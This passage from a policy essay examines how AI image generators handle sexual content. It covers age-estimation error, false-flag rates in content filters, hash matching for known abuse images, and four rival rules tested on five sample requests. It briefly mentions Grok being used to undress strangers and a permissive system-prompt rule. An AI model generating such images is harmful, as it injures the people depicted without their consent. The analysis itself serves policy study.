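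An average error of two or three years is a problem for a provider that has to make a yes-or-no decision near 18, because an error that size can make a 16-year-old pass for an adult. Shops deal with this by asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification. NIST simulated this practice in its first round of tests in 2024. On application photographs, programs wrongly passed between 4.7% and 35.3% of people who were too young, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*.

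Generated pictures are probably harder than application photographs, which are mostly frontal, because a face may be small, turned away or in shadow. In January 2026 NIST began to highlight how errors vary with the number of pixels between the eyes, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. That number may be low in a full-length nude.

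In 2025 OpenAI built a classifier to decide whether an uploaded photograph showed a child, and tested it on almost 4,000 images. It identified 97% of the realistic images of children, but a fifth of the images it labelled as realistic images of children were something else. It also failed to recognise 22.4% of the realistic images of adults. OpenAI tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, and says it may flag younger-looking adults. That is the right choice for sexual images, though it means some adults in their early twenties can't use their own pictures.

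NIST can score a program's age estimates because each person in its photographs has a recorded age. An invented woman has no recorded age, so an estimate of 22 is neither right nor wrong. A tester can only ask a group of people how old she looks and compare the program's estimate with their answers. People also disagree about how old someone looks, as the Australian reviewers of *Salò* did.

Age-estimation software aims to predict a person's actual age, which can differ from their apparent age. Given a photograph of a real 25-year-old who looks 16, a perfect estimator would return 25, but the relevant age under a law about how old someone "appears to be" is 16. A provider whose model generates images of invented people should therefore test its age-estimation software against human impressions of age, including impressions of the body and the setting, and not only against birth dates.

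A safety margin is still sensible. The provider could refuse any explicit picture whose figures look under 25. An invented person can't prove their age with a driving licence, as a young-looking adult can in a shop, so the refusal is final. But the user loses little by asking for an older character.

### Blocking a picture and reporting a person

How much a filter's mistakes matter depends on how rare prohibited requests are. To use made-up numbers, suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are prohibited. Its filter catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

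| | Prohibited | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 flags, or about 4.5%, are correct. The filter is quite accurate on each request, but permitted requests outnumber prohibited ones 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

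ShieldGemma 2's published results imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the permitted images in Google's sexual-content test. In that test, 87.6% of its flags were correct. If only one request in a thousand were prohibited, that share would fall to about 1%. Everyday requests are mostly easier to classify than test images, so the real share would probably be higher than 1%, but 87.6% would still be a very misleading estimate.

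A filter whose flags are correct only 4.5% of the time may be acceptable if a flag does nothing except block a picture. The service stops 950 prohibited pictures but also blocks about 20,000 permitted requests, and most of the users affected can try again or go elsewhere. Most people would accept that trade-off to stop CSAM, but probably not to enforce a ban on tasteful nudes.

If the service reported every flag to the authorities, about 21 of every 22 reports would be wrong, and each wrong report could lead to a search of somebody's home. Investigators would also have to sort through all the reports to find the 950 correct ones. For even half the flags to be correct, the filter would have to flag fewer than one permitted request in a thousand.

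A second check helps. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 900 correct flags and 400 wrong ones, an accuracy of 69%. But false flags probably aren't independent, since a charcoal nude that looks pornographic to one classifier will often look pornographic to another. Counting an account's past flags has a similar weakness, because a life-drawing teacher may set off the filter every week. A reviewer has to look at the flagged requests themselves, because their number proves little.

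Hash matching is a much more reliable tool for detecting abuse images that are already known. It compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of confirmed CSAM. A match is strong evidence because people have already examined the same picture. In its 2025 image generator, OpenAI rejected uploaded pictures that were confirmed matches, reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and banned the associated accounts.

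A newly generated picture has no fingerprint on any list, so only a classifier can find it. OpenAI's developer guidance, *Build with child safety in mind*, describes a Google tool that scores images so that reviewers can look at the most likely abuse first. The guidance also points to fingerprint lists that include AI-generated material, which can help services catch later copies.

A provider can therefore set different thresholds for different consequences. It could block a picture at a fairly low score, send it to a trained reviewer at a higher one, and report the user once the reviewer confirms what the picture shows. A flag that only blocked a picture should not count against the account, because in the example above most such flags would be mistakes.

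## Four rival rules tried on the same five requests

Even a perfect filter would need a rule to enforce, and people who campaign about sexual images disagree about what that rule should be. Most of their proposals resemble one of four: a blanket ban, a ban limited to images with real victims, a wider ban that includes eroticised abuse, and a grading system like the one for films. Their supporters mostly have criminal law, pornography sites or chatbots in mind, so applying the proposals to image models takes some interpretation.

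### Who wants what

Supporters of a blanket ban want general-purpose models to make no sexual images. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, wrote to OpenAI in July 2024 to oppose sexual content. NCOSE (2024) blamed the AI industry for nudification apps and for sexualised images of children on social media. When OpenAI announced erotica for adults the next year, NCOSE (2025) called age checks a good step but said sexual chatbots had harmed adults too.

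Some companies have similar rules. Fortune (2025) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said of erotic chatbots, "That's just not a service we're going to provide." Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list pornography, erotic content and depictions of sexual assault among the things the assistant should not produce, with the caveat that "context matters".

Free-speech advocates would forbid only what harms a real person. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, summarizes the main precedent for this view, a ruling on pictures made without real children, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. Malcolm (2025), in *Drawing the line*, wants to reserve the term CSAM for records of an actual crime against an identifiable victim. He would leave other worries about sexual fiction to educators, public-health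 workers and companies' own safety staff. A provider that agreed to draw everything without a real victim would therefore go further than he asks.

Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, campaigned for Britain's bans on rape pornography and sexual deepfakes. She would forbid both sexual images of real people made without their consent and realistic depictions of abuse presented for arousal. In *Why criminalise the possession of rape pornography?*, McGlynn and Rackley (2014) called such pornography a "cultural harm" because it eroticises violence and sustains a culture that doesn't take refusal seriously. They considered it over-simplistic to claim that people who watch it will go on to commit rape. On this view, a performer's consent doesn't make the material harmless to others, but people should be free to keep private recordings of consensual acts they took part in.

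Grading has two rather different sets of supporters. Sam Altman said OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" when he promised erotica to verified adults, according to an Associated Press report in This Is Tucson. He was mainly concerned with who could have the material. The BBFC wants the standards for discs to apply online too. Its president, Natasha Kaplinsky, argues that "what's illegal to distribute offline, should be illegal to distribute online". The board would still refuse some pornography to everyone. The comparison below uses the BBFC's version, because OpenAI limited Altman's to text and then shelved it.

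### The five requests

An art student asks for a charcoal study of a standing nude. A screenwriter asks for the scene after an assault, in which a woman in a torn coat sits on the edge of a bath while a friend phones the police. A third user asks for an explicit picture of two invented adults plainly in their forties, and a fourth asks for the same picture with a colleague's face on one of the bodies. The fifth asks for a sexualised drawing of a character who looks like a child, and says the character is an adult.

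The table applies each rule alone, without the laws of any particular country.

| Request | Blanket ban | Real victims only | Real victims and eroticised abuse | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-drawing nude | Depends on whether nudity counts as sexual | Make | Make | Make |
| Scene after an assault | Make | Make | Make | Make, with an age rating for the theme |
| Explicit invented adults | Refuse | Make | Make, unless it presents abuse | Make for verified adults |
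| Same picture, colleague's face | Refuse | Refuse without her consent | Refuse without her consent | Refuse without her consent, which needs a separate check |
| Sexualised drawing, childlike figure | Refuse | Make | Probably refuse | Refuse |

The rules differ on the nude mostly because of their wording. Midjourney's rule bans a life study, though few people find one sexual. Gemini's guidelines are more permissive, because they are against showing "sexual body parts in an explicit manner".

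None of the four camps has a reason to refuse the scene set after the assault. A screenwriter might still have trouble getting it, because a cautious reviewer could treat a picture about an assault as a depiction of one.

The explicit picture of invented adults divides the camps most evenly. NCOSE is concerned about the person who wants it, while free-speech advocates see nobody who needs protection. McGlynn objects to eroticised abuse, and in a release from Durham University (2026) she presents her campaign as a defence of sexual freedom. Under her rule, whether the picture is explicit matters less than whether someone in it seems to be suffering for the viewer's pleasure.

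All four rules prohibit the picture with the colleague's face, but for different reasons. If she gave proper consent, only the blanket ban would still prohibit it. An age rating can't show whether she gave that consent.

The camps could also disagree if the user promised to keep the picture private. Someone who counted only direct harm might ask how a picture that nobody else sees can hurt the woman it depicts. McGlynn (2024), in *Criminalising the Creation and Solicitation of Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, answers that victims live in constant vigilance because more pictures may follow and someone may share them. A simpler reason for a provider to refuse is that it can't enforce the promise. Teenagers as well as celebrities have reason to fear these pictures. Thorn (2025), an American child-safety organisation, reports that one in eight teenagers personally knows someone targeted by deepfake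 nudes, though the proportion who are victims could be much lower because several classmates may know the same victim.

Only the free-speech advocates' rule gives a provider no reason to refuse the sexualised drawing, because that rule concerns real victims and no real child is involved. McGlynn's 2014 argument was about realistic pornography, but *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) also criticises sexual role-play with cartoon-like characters and asks the British government to review the criminal law on simulated child abuse. The BBFC already refuses pornography in which adults role-play as children, so it is very unlikely to accept a figure who looks like a child. Claiming that the character is an adult doesn't change the answer under any of the four rules.

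### Blanket bans and where refused users go

The best technical argument for a blanket ban is that a model can combine things it learned separately, so one trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography may produce CSAM. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) describes this as a continuing risk, and Thorn advises developers to separate material about children from adult sexual material.

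A general-purpose model needs pictures of children, or can hardly do without them, because customers want birthday cards and schoolbook illustrations, but it doesn't need pornography. A specialist company could train a model on pornography and include only adults in the data, although young-looking adults would leave some risk. Thorn's advice therefore supports a ban on pornography for general-purpose models but doesn't require one for every service.

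NCOSE's argument about users is weaker. NCOSE says that adults who use romantic or sexual AI tools, especially young men, report more depression and lower life satisfaction. But depressed people may be more likely to seek out an artificial partner, and the claim mainly concerns chatbots, not pictures.

The main objection to a ban is that refused users can go elsewhere. Suleyman expected this, adding, "Other companies will build that." Some users will turn to services with few filters or run a model on their own computers. Pfefferkorn notes that developers' terms often prohibit pornographic or illegal uses, but that developers can't thoroughly enforce them. An adult who wanted only an image of the invented couple might then pay a service that also makes fake nudes of real people.

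This is a reasonable argument for letting some company generate the picture of the invented couple, with checks on apparent age and real faces, but a poor one for generating the picture of the colleague, which no filter can make acceptable without her consent. Convenience probably matters too. Grok put image editing inside a social network, and probably not everyone who used it to undress a stranger would otherwise have installed a model at home. Neither Suleyman nor Thorn estimates how many refused users go elsewhere.

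Other companies can also make it harder to move to another model. Thorn found that sites hosting downloadable models don't consistently check them before publication, and search engines don't consistently remove abusive tools from their results. Companies working with Thorn removed hundreds of models built to create child abuse images, according partly to the companies' own reports. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* holds hosting sites partly responsible because other people can alter a model after a well-intentioned company releases it.

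A ban also limits artists. The art student can hire a life model or use a book of photographs, but an amateur making a frank graphic novel about a marriage may not be able to draw it or pay someone else to. Companies can reduce this effect by exempting non-sexual nudity, as Google's wording appears to do.

### When there is no real victim

A provider that forbade only images with real victims would have to make realistic sexual images of children who don't exist. Few companies would want to, and it would be reckless because the provider could not be certain that a generated face did not belong to a real person. Its pictures would also make real victims harder to identify, the problem that troubled the judges in *Anderegg*.

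Malcolm worries about what happens when the state punishes fiction. He cites a 17-year-old girl in Costa Rica whom police arrested over artwork on her blog. He also cites an Australian author who faces the same charges as people who record child abuse, over a novel whose characters are adults. FIRE notes a similar danger for films, and says *Traffic* and *American Beauty* would have broken the 1996 law that the U.S. Supreme Court struck down in *Ashcroft*.

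He also argues that prosecuting fiction takes resources away from real victims, citing a report by his own organisation, the Center for Online Safety and Liberty. According to the report, British prosecutions over real abuse images have fallen by nearly 60% since their peak in 2016–17, while those over fictional content have risen by about a third and now make up roughly 40% of the total.

These percentages imply that for every 100 prosecutions over real images at the peak, there were about 20 over fiction. On the same scale, there are now about 40 over real images and 27 over fiction. Seven extra fiction cases are unlikely to have displaced 60 cases about real children, unless each fiction case took far more work. Most of the rise in fiction's share comes from the fall in prosecutions over real images, which needs a different explanation.

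Malcolm goes too far when he says no empirical evidence supports the idea that such material encourages abuse. The Seventh Circuit called the research inconclusive, which is a safer description. He also quotes *Ashcroft*, an American decision, as if it stated international human-rights law, but Canada's Supreme Court upheld a ban that covers imaginary children.

His case against imprisoning people for drawings is still good, but it doesn't give a company much reason to produce them. FIRE has argued in court that the First Amendment applies to what AI systems produce, in a lawsuit brought by a mother whose son killed himself after using a chatbot. If FIRE is right, American governments would find it hard to forbid many lawful pictures, and probably also hard to make an unwilling company produce them.

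### Deciding what counts as eroticised abuse

McGlynn's rule requires someone to decide whether a picture presents abuse for arousal, and an honest account of an assault can be easy to misread. A woman drawing a comic about being raped as an adult might show herself looking calm, because she was in shock, and her attacker enjoying himself. A reviewer who saw only that panel could mistake it for pornography. People who enjoy consensual bondage have reason to worry too, as the Canadian bookshop cases after *Butler* showed.

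McGlynn and Rackley dealt with much of this in 2014. They wanted courts to consider the description, sound and story that come with an image, as Scottish law already did. They also proposed a broader defence for consenting participants and a public-good defence for works of art. They said the law should not target private depictions of consensual bondage.

Those protections work better in court than in an image model, where nobody took part in the scene and a classifier may receive only one panel. A provider that adopted McGlynn's rule would have to let its reviewers see the surrounding pages and let the survivor appeal to a person.

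The evidence of cultural harm is also hard to assess. McGlynn says the messages in mainstream pornography affect even people who never watch it, and she found in her research that one in eight titles on the main sites describes sexual violence. The titles show how sites present their videos, but not what viewers take from them. There is even less evidence on AI. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women, half of them about a single product, Replika. Applying those results to still images requires a further inference.

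One private picture probably does very little to a culture, but a provider makes pictures for millions of people, so its policy is more like a publisher's list. According to McGlynn and colleagues, xAI's published instructions for Grok included "no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes". The cultural argument is stronger against a company that adopts such a policy than against any single user.

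### Grading images and checking identity

An image service that checks ages could hold more revealing records than a pornography site does. A pornography site records which videos someone opened, while an image service records what the person wants to see, in their own words and perhaps refined over fifty attempts. If the service also held a copy of the user's passport, a thief who stole its records would have everything needed for blackmail. FIRE opposed age checks in *Paxton*, filing a brief that urged the U.S. Supreme Court to rule for the pornography industry.

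A separate company could check the passport, tell the image service only that the user is an adult, and delete its copy. That would remove the most serious risk, but it would not make users anonymous, because most would still have an email address and a payment card on file. They would also have to trust two companies instead of one.

Other critics think age checks distract from content. The Victims' Commissioner's *Submission to the Call for Evidence on Pornography Regulation, Legislation and Enforcement* (2024) argues that children will almost inevitably see pornography, so regulation must deal with what the pornography shows. McGlynn regrets that Britain's Online Safety Act introduced age checks instead of the stronger content rules she had recommended.

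These criticisms apply much more to Altman's plan than to the BBFC's. If the BBFC got its way on depictions of non-consensual activity, adults and any child who got past the age check would find less abusive material. The BBFC and McGlynn want nearly the same thing on this point.

Scale is a harder problem for the BBFC's approach. The board can watch a film, but it can't examine every picture an image model makes, so a classifier would have to assign the grades. The board's offer to audit online pornography suggests a workable arrangement, in which the provider could grade its own pictures while the board tested a random sample and published the error rate.

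The BBFC has come close to a role like this before. It became Britain's age-check regulator for pornography in February 2018, and says in a statement that it had every system ready when the government decided instead to make age checks part of a broader strategy on online harms.

### Facts that excuse and facts that exclude

Purpose, merit and audience can each excuse a picture that a provider would otherwise refuse. A film can justify showing the aftermath of violence, and an anatomy lesson can justify nudity. A provider should be slow to judge merit, because critics have not yet assessed a newly requested picture and bad artists deserve the same rules as good ones. A verified adult audience can justify explicitness.

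A policy should also exclude a sexual picture, whatever the user says it is for, if a figure in it looks like a child or if it shows an identifiable person who hasn't consented. Consent can lift only the second exclusion, and it must come from the person depicted.

The difference becomes clear if the user is lying. Someone who falsely claims to be a screenwriter may get an unpleasant picture of a woman after an assault, but the woman doesn't exist. If someone falsely claims that a colleague agreed to a nude, the colleague suffers, though she had no part in the conversation. A false claim of research or art could likewise put a sexual image of a child into circulation. A provider can accept that it will believe some users who lie, but not when the lie harms someone else.

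Company rules don't always distinguish between these facts. In Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), the possible exceptions for art, education and similar purposes apply to "these policies". Read literally, that includes the bans on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery in the same list. Google surely doesn't intend that, and it could attach the exceptions only to the rules that need them.

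Realistic abuse of an invented adult is a harder case. McGlynn and colleagues want companies to give safeguards against sexual violence the same priority as child safety, so that neither users nor developers can override them. That seems right for pictures of real people, but it would be too strict for invented scenes if the subject alone triggered a refusal, because the screenwriter's request would be refused too. A provider could look first at how the picture presents the assault. If it invites the viewer to share the attacker's pleasure, saying it is for a film shouldn't make it acceptable. The BBFC cut such shots from *I Spit on Your Grave* even though they were part of a real film.

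Firm exclusions limit what survivors can depict. A woman telling the story of her own childhood abuse can't have a sexual image of herself as a child. Someone assaulted as an adult may want her attacker to be recognisable in an explicit picture, but she can't consent on his behalf. Many people would side with her, and a court that heard the evidence might too. An image service can't distinguish her from a stalker who tells the same story, so it would have to give the attacker an invented face, even if his real one matters to her account.
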